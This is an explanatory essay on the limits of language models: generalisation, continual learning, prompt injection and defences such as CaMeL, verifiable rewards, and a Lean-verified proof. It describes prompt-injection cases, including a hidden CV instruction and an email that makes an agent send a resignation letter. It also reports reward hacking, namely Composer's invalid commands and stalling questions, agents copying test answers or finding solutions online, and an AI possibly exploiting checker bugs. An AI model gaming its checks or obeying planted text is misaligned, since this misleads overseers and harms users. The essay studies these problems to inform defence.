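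One argument that models have general ability is that their scores have risen faster on each new version of the ARC-AGI test. Models took more than four years to go from 0% to 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, but only 14 months to go from 3% to above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to go from below 1% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to a post copied to an online forum, Chollet had expected the progress on ARC-AGI-3 to take about a year, depending on how much developers targeted the test. The faster progress could mean that models generalise better, or that developers have become quicker at preparing models for a new test format once they have seen it.

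Mathematics gives better evidence against the idea that LLMs can only repeat what they have seen. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. No proof existed before then, so the training data could not have contained one. But a proof search can discard any number of failed attempts, so the result doesn't show how often a model solves an unfamiliar problem on the first try.

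### A test that could separate the two

Models' scores on the day a new test comes out, before anyone can train for it, do little to show which reading is right. The wider-training reading predicts low scores at launch and a rapid rise afterwards, as happened with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. But designers want a test that current models fail and have little reason to publish one that models pass, so launch scores would be low on either reading. The same will apply to ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans for early 2027 and which is meant to test whether models can invent new ideas.

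A fairer experiment would start with, say, 20 new kinds of puzzle that the designers chose without checking how models did on them. They would test current models and ordinary people on all 20, then publish ten at random and keep the other ten secret. If the next generation of models improved about equally on both halves, general ability would have grown, but if they improved only on the published half, developers would just have widened the range of familiar problems. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, so the designers would have to trust the developer not to train on the secret ones.

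To test more cleanly whether skill on ARC-AGI-3 comes from training on puzzles and games, developers could train two copies of a model, one with that material and one without. If both did well, the skill must have come from something more general.

The experiment might give an intermediate result, because wide training can itself produce general skills. Someone who has played a hundred board games learns the next one faster, having picked up habits such as testing one rule at a time. We would normally call that generalisation, even though it came from practice. The important question is how widely such habits apply, and ARC-AGI-3 shows only that they now apply to a particular family of small, tidy games.

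### Whether the difference matters at work

Which reading is right matters only to employers with some jobs unlike the training data. Suppose the insurer's model gets 0.5% of ordinary claims wrong but 30% of unusual ones. If one claim in 100 is unusual, its overall error rate is about 0.8%, and the insurer gains about $4 per claim by using the model without checking its decisions. If a flood or a rewritten policy raises the unusual share to 5%, the error rate rises to about 2%, and the insurer loses about $20 per claim. A trial in a month with few unusual claims would not reveal this risk.

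How well models generalise also affects the spread of useful applications. If they generalise well, a firm can give them a job that no developer has thought about. If each kind of work needs its own training, developers will cover programming and other large markets first, and small trades may wait for years. Applications would then grow more slowly, but they would keep growing as long as training for the next kind of work earned more than it cost.

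A firm can narrow the gap by explaining its rules in the prompt. The reasoning models in Albright and colleagues' study followed strange soccer rules perfectly after reading them. But someone must first write the rules down, and much of what an experienced employee knows about a job has never been written.

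## Models that do not learn from their own work

A new employee picks up such unwritten knowledge by doing the job. An LLM can't, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction affects the model's answers only while it remains in the input. It has no effect on the next conversation unless a person or program saves it as a note and adds the note to the new input. Researchers call the ability to keep improving after training "continual learning".

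Suppose the insurer has an unwritten rule about water damage that affects one claim in 50, and the model gets all those claims wrong. A new employee might make the mistake three times before learning from a colleague's corrections. A model that handles 1,000 claims a month would still be making it 20 times a month after a year. That alone is an error rate of 2%, too high for the insurer to use the model unchecked. One line in the prompt might fix the problem, but only after someone has noticed the pattern and described it correctly. A real job may have hundreds of such rules, and experienced staff can't always explain the ones they follow.

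### Patel's argument

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that this weakness, more than timid management, explains why large companies had not rebuilt their work around LLMs. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve over time. A model's suggestions improved within a session after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the next session began.

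Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Summaries of earlier sessions have the same weakness. Claude Code, a programming agent, often undid improvements it had worked out with Patel because its summary left out the reasons for them. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

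In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used the argument to criticize the developers' own strategy of paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a separate training project for every such task would cost more than it was worth.

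Advance training could save money even if every copy of a model could learn on the job, because a developer can teach a skill once and copy it to millions of users. Firms hire qualified accountants for much the same reason. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but the choice between advance training and learning on the job is less stark than he makes it. His macrophage example is a stronger case for learning on the job, because the necessary knowledge may exist in only one laboratory.

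Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a related criticism in a 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, so they have no real goal and nothing to correct them during use. He wants systems that learn constantly from the results of their own actions, without a separate training phase. Post-training lets LLMs learn from results, but it ends before customers start using the model.

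In a reply to Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that people probably learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree. He also thought that for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding models back.

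### Past work kept in the input

The simplest substitute for learning is to put records of earlier tasks in the model's input. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this with changing the model's weights. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was given 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one software project, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries. Tasks in the same setting were similar enough that lessons from one could help with the next. The score counted only attempts the agent made at a task before it had learned anything from that task.

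| What the agent carried forward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Changes to its weights from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in its input | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Agents that could see past attempts spent less time looking up how the apps worked or where to find things, but they skipped checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking, although it added only 2.2 percentage points to the best result. Few jobs could offer the same setup, in which the agent made 16 attempts at a time and an automatic grader scored all of them.

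Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested stronger models on six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, and halfway through, the tables get new names. The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement an agent achieves:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

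An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, gained 25.4%. More elaborate memory systems did no better. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 8.6% with ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. The agents often kept relying on early, mistaken conclusions even when feedback contradicted them.

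Even a quick learner would probably gain well under 100%, because the first tasks come before there has been any chance to learn, so a gain of 25% does not mean that people would learn four times as much. The models also date from early 2026 or before. Still, the study shows that agents left a lot of useful experience unused even when all of it was available to them.

The length of a history alone can lower a model's accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggested. Lessons can also interfere with one another. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how examples of one task in the input can make a model worse at another, although its weights haven't changed.

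### Notes and retrieval

An agent can shorten its input by saving brief notes instead of whole attempts. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights kept notes on which of its results had succeeded and what corrections it had received. With these notes, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single try as it did with a fixed set of reference documents. The notes also helped agents solve 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. Notes from one model were useful to another, so a firm could keep using its agents' notes when it changed models.

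*Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that when a model rereads all its notes for each job, the total text it processes can grow with the square of the number of jobs. If each job adds a 200-token note, the model will have read about 100 million tokens of notes after 1,000 jobs and 400 million after 2,000.

Retrieval avoids most of this cost by searching the notes and adding only the relevant ones to the input. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that searches get worse as outdated and low-quality entries pile up. If the insurer changed its water-damage rule, for example, a search might return the old version. Someone, or the agent itself, has to remove notes as well as write them.

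New lessons can also displace old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions after reviewing its mistakes. GEPA raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared after it rewrote the instructions for biology.

### Lessons written into the weights

A firm can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the firm's own material. The same weights support many skills, so changing them to teach the model one thing can damage its other skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

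In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen3 model 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, they tested the model on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training for each fact only repeated one statement in two formats, and 46% when the training used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model, with the relevant fact in its prompt, got 91% under a more lenient marking scheme. For isolated facts, then, putting the fact in the prompt works much better than fine-tuning.

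How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. In a separate test with ten later facts, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact if the later training was varied, and 8% to 9% if it was repetitive. The way they had taught the first fact made no clear difference.

Training on a fact had raised the probability the model gave to the sentence stating it. For facts taught by repetition, a median of 69% of that increase remained even when the model now failed every question about the fact. The model seems to have lost more of its ability to use these facts than of the facts themselves.

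Several methods reduce forgetting but also limit new learning. A common one trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that models trained this way forget less but also learn less. Another method uses the model's previous version as a teacher, so that new training doesn't change its existing abilities too much. It was the only one of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks in a sequence. But methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated facts.

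On some tasks, updating a model's weights can still work better than giving it notes. In one test where the agent faced an adversary, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates carried over better to later situations and caused less forgetting than keeping experience in the input.

Developers also have an administrative reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights. An insurer whose model changed every night would not know whether last month's safety tests still applied. Replacing the transformer with another architecture would not remove this difficulty or catastrophic forgetting, which researchers observed in neural networks decades before transformers existed.

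### A commercial model that learns from its users

The company behind the programming tool Cursor already updates models from everyday use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how it first did this with autocomplete, by learning from which suggestions users accepted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the company extended the approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code.

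Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for lost skills and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

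The model also learned to cheat during training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately giving one when it was likely to fail a task. Later it began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

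Composer shows that a transformer in commercial use can keep learning through updates to its weights. But it learns what suits Cursor's users in general, from far more feedback than one small firm could provide, whereas a new employee learns one firm's habits from a few corrections. Cursor was still exploring ways to tailor Composer to individual organisations.

### Networks that change as they read

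Other designs build the updates into the network itself. Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads. For each token, the model produces a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, which is the information to store under it. The memory *M* tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

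(*M*(*k*) − *v*)²

The memory then updates itself in two steps:

*S* ← η*S* − θ × (slope of the error)

*M* ← (1 − α)*M* + *S*

A large error means the text was surprising, so the weights change more. θ controls the size of the change, η controls how much of the previous changes carries over, and α controls how much old contents fade. The model sets all three as it reads.

Suppose the memory has a single weight and returns 2 for a key of 1, when the correct value is 10. If θ is 0.25 and the other two numbers are zero, the weight moves from 2 to 6. When the same pair comes up again, the surprise is smaller, and the weight moves from 6 to 8.

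Google's later Nested Learning work extends this to several memories that update at different speeds, some changing with the current passage and others more slowly. The researchers tested Titans with up to 760 million weights and the later design with up to 1.3 billion. Both are much smaller than the nine-billion-weight Qwen model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, so it isn't clear how well they would work at the size of a leading model.

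A network that changes as it processes text may still lose everything it learned afterwards. The memory in Titans starts afresh with each new text, so it helps with long inputs but does not accumulate months of experience. In-place test-time training, which adjusts some of an ordinary LLM's weights for each input, also resets between inputs. It showed no steady improvement across the three tasks in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, as expected of a method that carries nothing forward. Keeping the changes would let lessons build up but would also bring back the risk of overwriting old skills.

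### Whether a long enough input could do the same job

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that models can't make up for their fixed weights by learning everything they need from their input. He imagines an LLM trained on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given several textbooks on the subject in its input. He predicts that it would fail on difficult questions that go beyond the books.

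Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and a network has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a sequence before it produces a token. The model can write notes, but he says the next run of the network has to interpret them with the same unchanged weights, so the notes are as incomprehensible to it as the textbook.

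Byrnes's main opponent in the discussion replies that a written explanation can carry the result of one run of the network into the early layers of the next. The network also keeps some of its calculations from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to work everything out again. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly, and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. The opponent agrees that current models are bad at this.

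Merrill and Sabharwal's proof rules out the strongest version of Byrnes's claim, because a transformer that writes enough steps could simulate a program that learns. Byrnes accepts this but considers it unrealistic, since the model would follow the program without understanding the subject. The disagreement is therefore about what is practical, and Byrnes notes that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Notes clearly help when one line can sum up everything so far, such as the current order of five cups, but it is much less clear that they would help with a new branch of mathematics.

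GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are some evidence for the optimists, but a small game has far fewer connected ideas than linear algebra.

Most jobs don't require inventing a new branch of mathematics. The insurer's water-damage rule uses concepts that LLMs already have, and a clear note could convey it. Byrnes thinks LLMs can imitate a person who has spent a month learning introductory category theory, an established field that their training data cover. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that LLMs will found new sciences than that they can learn an office's routines. Patel's objection applies to ordinary offices, but it depends on how well models can record and use the small lessons of a job, which training may improve.

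*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to learn from their own work. After a task, a model would write notes, and its reward would depend on how well it performed with those notes on later tasks, both similar and unrelated. The unrelated tasks would teach it when to ignore a note, and a length penalty would keep the notes from becoming longer than the input. The author had not yet tested the proposal.

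## Instructions and data in the same text

An agent's notes, the developer's rules, the user's request, a customer's email and the text of a web page all enter the network as one sequence of tokens. Developers add special tokens to mark where each part begins and ends, but the network has to learn from training how much weight to give them. It may therefore treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. Planting such a sentence on purpose is called prompt injection.

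In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. The article gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. If a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it, the model may follow that instruction.

### The comparison with databases

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language used to query them. Many websites built each database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. If the text was itself a command, the database could run it.

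Parameterised queries solve this problem. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so whatever the visitor types can only fill the blank. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

David C argues that an LLM does not distinguish instructions from data, because it processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token. He therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

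A network with separate inputs for instructions and data might help, but it would not fully solve the problem. A database programmer knows in advance which part is the command. But someone who asks an agent to handle the morning's email wants it to act on a colleague's request to move a meeting and ignore a stranger's request for the payroll. Both requests are sentences in an email, so any system that does this job has to judge which ones to follow. People make the same judgement, and a fraudulent email may fool only some of them, but an attack that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy.

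### Statements by developers and the NCSC

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called the problem "far from" solved. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. OpenAI still expects to keep reducing the risk and hopes users will eventually be able to trust an agent as they would a careful colleague. David C's stricter advice is that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

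By July 2026 some statements were more optimistic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, based on 129 browser tests in which no attack succeeded. Later results in other settings were much worse.

### Which applications are at risk

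The danger is greatest for an agent that reads material from strangers, has access to private data and can act on its own. If an LLM only summarises public web pages, an attacker can distort the summary but can't make the model leak private data it doesn't have. An assistant that sorts a company's inbox and sends replies has all three properties. So does a browser agent logged in to its user's accounts, or a programming agent that reads outside code and holds the company's passwords.

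The insurer's agent would have them too if it read claimants' letters, looked up their records and paid their claims. The cost model used an average loss of $2,000 per undetected error, but an attacker would choose the most expensive error available and could keep trying. A low error rate on ordinary claims is therefore a poor measure of this risk.

OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts where possible, to check each request for confirmation carefully, and to give it narrow tasks. These precautions make the agent safer but less useful. An agent that needs confirmation before it sends any email saves less time, and one without access to an account can't do any work there.

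### Training a model to rank its sources

One kind of defence is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. The developer's rules usually come first, then the user's request, and web pages and other outside material come last. Developers show the model conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the one with more authority.

OpenAI trained another LLM to attack its browser agent and find conflicts that the model still handles badly. The attacker tries an attack on a simulated copy of the agent, then revises it based on how the copy reasoned and acted. OpenAI then trains the real agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

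This training makes models less likely to obey instructions in outside text, but it doesn't rule this out. OpenAI acknowledges that firm guarantees are difficult. Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as a program that checks incoming text for planted instructions and another that blocks suspicious actions. These usually rely on trained models too, so they can make mistakes.

### Measured success rates

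Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests with and without such safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario.

| Setting | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
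|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding results exaggerate the everyday risk in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the test. A real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 attempts unnoticed.

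The browser result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attacks, because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and so were not adapted to Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. For example, Opus 5 had a perfect browser score in July, but in September the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against it without added safeguards and 18% with them.

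The high coding figure for Fable 5.1 is due to a filter that passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects a possible cybersecurity risk. All the stronger attacker's successes came from replies by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable may be much harder to attack successfully than the table suggests. But the filter may also have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so we can't tell how Fable would have handled them. A customer's risk depends on the whole system, including the older model.

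Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from different developers, using attacks that people devised in public competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the best model from another developer), and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. As with hallucination rates, this wide range shows that developers can greatly reduce the problem without a new architecture.

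A model's score on this benchmark can also get worse when the attacks change. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the test, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model.

Models have still improved greatly in some settings. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded at least once in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. The drop is large, though the attacker may have changed between the two tests.

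### A program that limits what outside text can influence

Another kind of defence assumes that outside text will sometimes fool the model and limits the damage. David C recommends a rule from a social media discussion that an LLM reading something from an outsider should have no more power than that outsider. The Record reports that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

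CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is less restrictive. It splits the work between two LLMs and an ordinary program, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. Suppose an employee at the insurer asks for a summary of a claimant's letter and wants it emailed to a colleague:

1. A "privileged" LLM sees the employee's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised and emails the summary to the colleague.
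2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the letter.
3. A "quarantined" LLM reads the letter and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. Before the interpreter sends the email, it checks the contents and the recipient against the insurer's security rules.

For the last step, the interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. A rule could then stop the interpreter from sending a customer's medical records to an outside address.

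An instruction in the letter can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Much like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the commands before any outside text arrives. David C is right that an LLM has no internal boundary between commands and data, but developers can build one in the surrounding software.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues found that agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence.

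The loss is probably greater in work that nobody can plan in advance. CaMeL's program can choose between steps based on the letter's contents, but only if the privileged LLM wrote those choices into the program beforehand. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault often can't choose its third step until it has read the result of the second.

CaMeL also can't protect an LLM's judgement of the outside text itself. In the recruiter's case, the quarantined LLM has to read the CV to score it, so hidden text could still raise the score. If the insurer's program paid every claim the quarantined LLM approved, a claimant whose letter manipulated the LLM's decision would get the money. The insurer would need a separate check on large payments.

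Protection can also fail in systems with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent its own CaMeL protection, but one agent could include outside text in its request to the next. The receiving agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the outside text could change that agent's plan. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

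In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the extended version, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the best ones. As LLMs improve, this kind of protection may therefore reduce task completion less, even if the models never become immune to prompt injection.

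### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's AI tools. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the North Korean attackers began their campaign in June. They got into two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October they used the AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers.

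Reports differ on how much the tool mattered. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the tool alongside the fake recruitment and a tampered download. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises the interview in its headline. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to employees who let AI write their code.

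Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the use of the victim's own AI was the new part of the attack. The other steps used familiar methods, such as a malicious file and reused passwords, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". His company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his account fits the sequence of events, since the hackers were already inside before they used the tool.

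The theft is weak evidence about prompt injection in particular. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can give an AI tool instructions directly, without hiding them in a document. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would follow them, because they would seem to come from its user. Tighter limits on what the tool could do would help against both kinds of attack.

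## Work that no program can check

Limiting an agent's tools reduces the damage from a bad decision but doesn't make the decision better. To improve decisions, developers rely mainly on training, and the training behind much of the recent progress needs a dependable way to tell good results from bad ones. A program can often do this for mathematics and code, but no program can tell whether a legal brief will persuade a judge or whether two hospitals should merge.

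### Verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts. In one common version, the model tries the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 point and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the two successful chains of thought much more likely and the other six slightly less likely.

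Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that its developers don't know. But if all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

They also need a very large number of scores. Eight attempts at each of 100,000 problems make 800,000 attempts. Scoring them all costs $800 if a program can score each one for a tenth of a cent, but $40 million if each one takes $50 worth of an expert's time. For some work the wait is a bigger obstacle than the price, since it may take years to find out whether a business plan was any good.

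A check that is easy to run can also do harm if a model can pass it without doing the task. Suppose one of eight attempts at a programming problem copies the expected answers from the test file and passes, and two of the seven honest attempts also pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375. The cheating attempt is 0.625 above that average, while the honest attempts are on average 0.09 below it. Training that favors above-average attempts therefore shifts the model from honest work toward cheating.

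Cursor's Composer learned to give invalid commands in much the same way. When METR tested agents on open-source projects in 2025, several took another shortcut by finding the human programmer's finished solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has an unusually good check in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In November 2026, this check confirmed the best-known result obtained with an LLM, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

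The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026) gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, the expected number of primes up to *n* would differ from the actual number by not much more than √*n*. Up to one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below √*n*, which is 1,000.

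Mathematicians had already proved a related statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses multiplicity, which is the number of times a zero of an expression is repeated. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity two at 3. Finding multiplicity involves derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation for the primes. This led them to chain theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude then suggested making the chain √*X* steps long for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, with each step imitating multiplicity.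 Alpöge mentions tens of equally striking contributions and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed four things within a day:

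- The Lean version of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers in different programming languages.

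Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks with Claude's help. The proof had taken weeks to find, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker finished checking all of it in under 28 minutes.

Aaronson points out that even Lean has had bugs, including some that allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one. The volunteers guarded against this by using several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on a plain export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Few other kinds of work have a test this hard to cheat.

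Ordinary written proofs have no automatic checker. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model from 2025, wrote for three research questions. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important unjustified claim. In one, the model called a false statement "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it. The proof checker Lean would have rejected that step, but a hurried reader might accept it.

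### OpenAI's October release

Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician, so his proof is weak evidence of what a model can do with less help. OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

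The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. That is a remarkable result in mathematics, where researchers can identify and discard the failures. A consultant who was right 9% of the time would be useless unless clients could tell which advice to follow.

About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. The three withdrawn papers must have been among the 55% without a certificate. On its own, this is weak evidence that the certificates made a difference, because if they made none, there would still be about a 17% chance that all three came from that group.

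### How far the methods extend

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "genuinely amazing" but doubts that it has much bearing on other fields. In his view, Claude could not have found it without Alpöge's guidance. The proof also depended on Lean, which he counts as symbolic AI, and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a triumph of computing power that led to little outside chess.

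The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas LLMs also write software and answer medical questions. Human guidance seems less essential after OpenAI's release. The missing libraries may be a smaller obstacle too, since Alpöge's proof contains about eight times as much Lean code as Mathlib. Marcus also complains about the proof's length, but five days after the announcement there was a 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed with computer checks.

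Marcus's point about verification is stronger. More Lean code would not help a hospital decide how to treat a patient, because the hard part is stating what a correct decision would be. He quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or prepare a corporate tax return. These two examples differ, because a program can check much of a tax return against the rules, but nobody can replay a negotiation to see whether a firmer offer would have got a better price.

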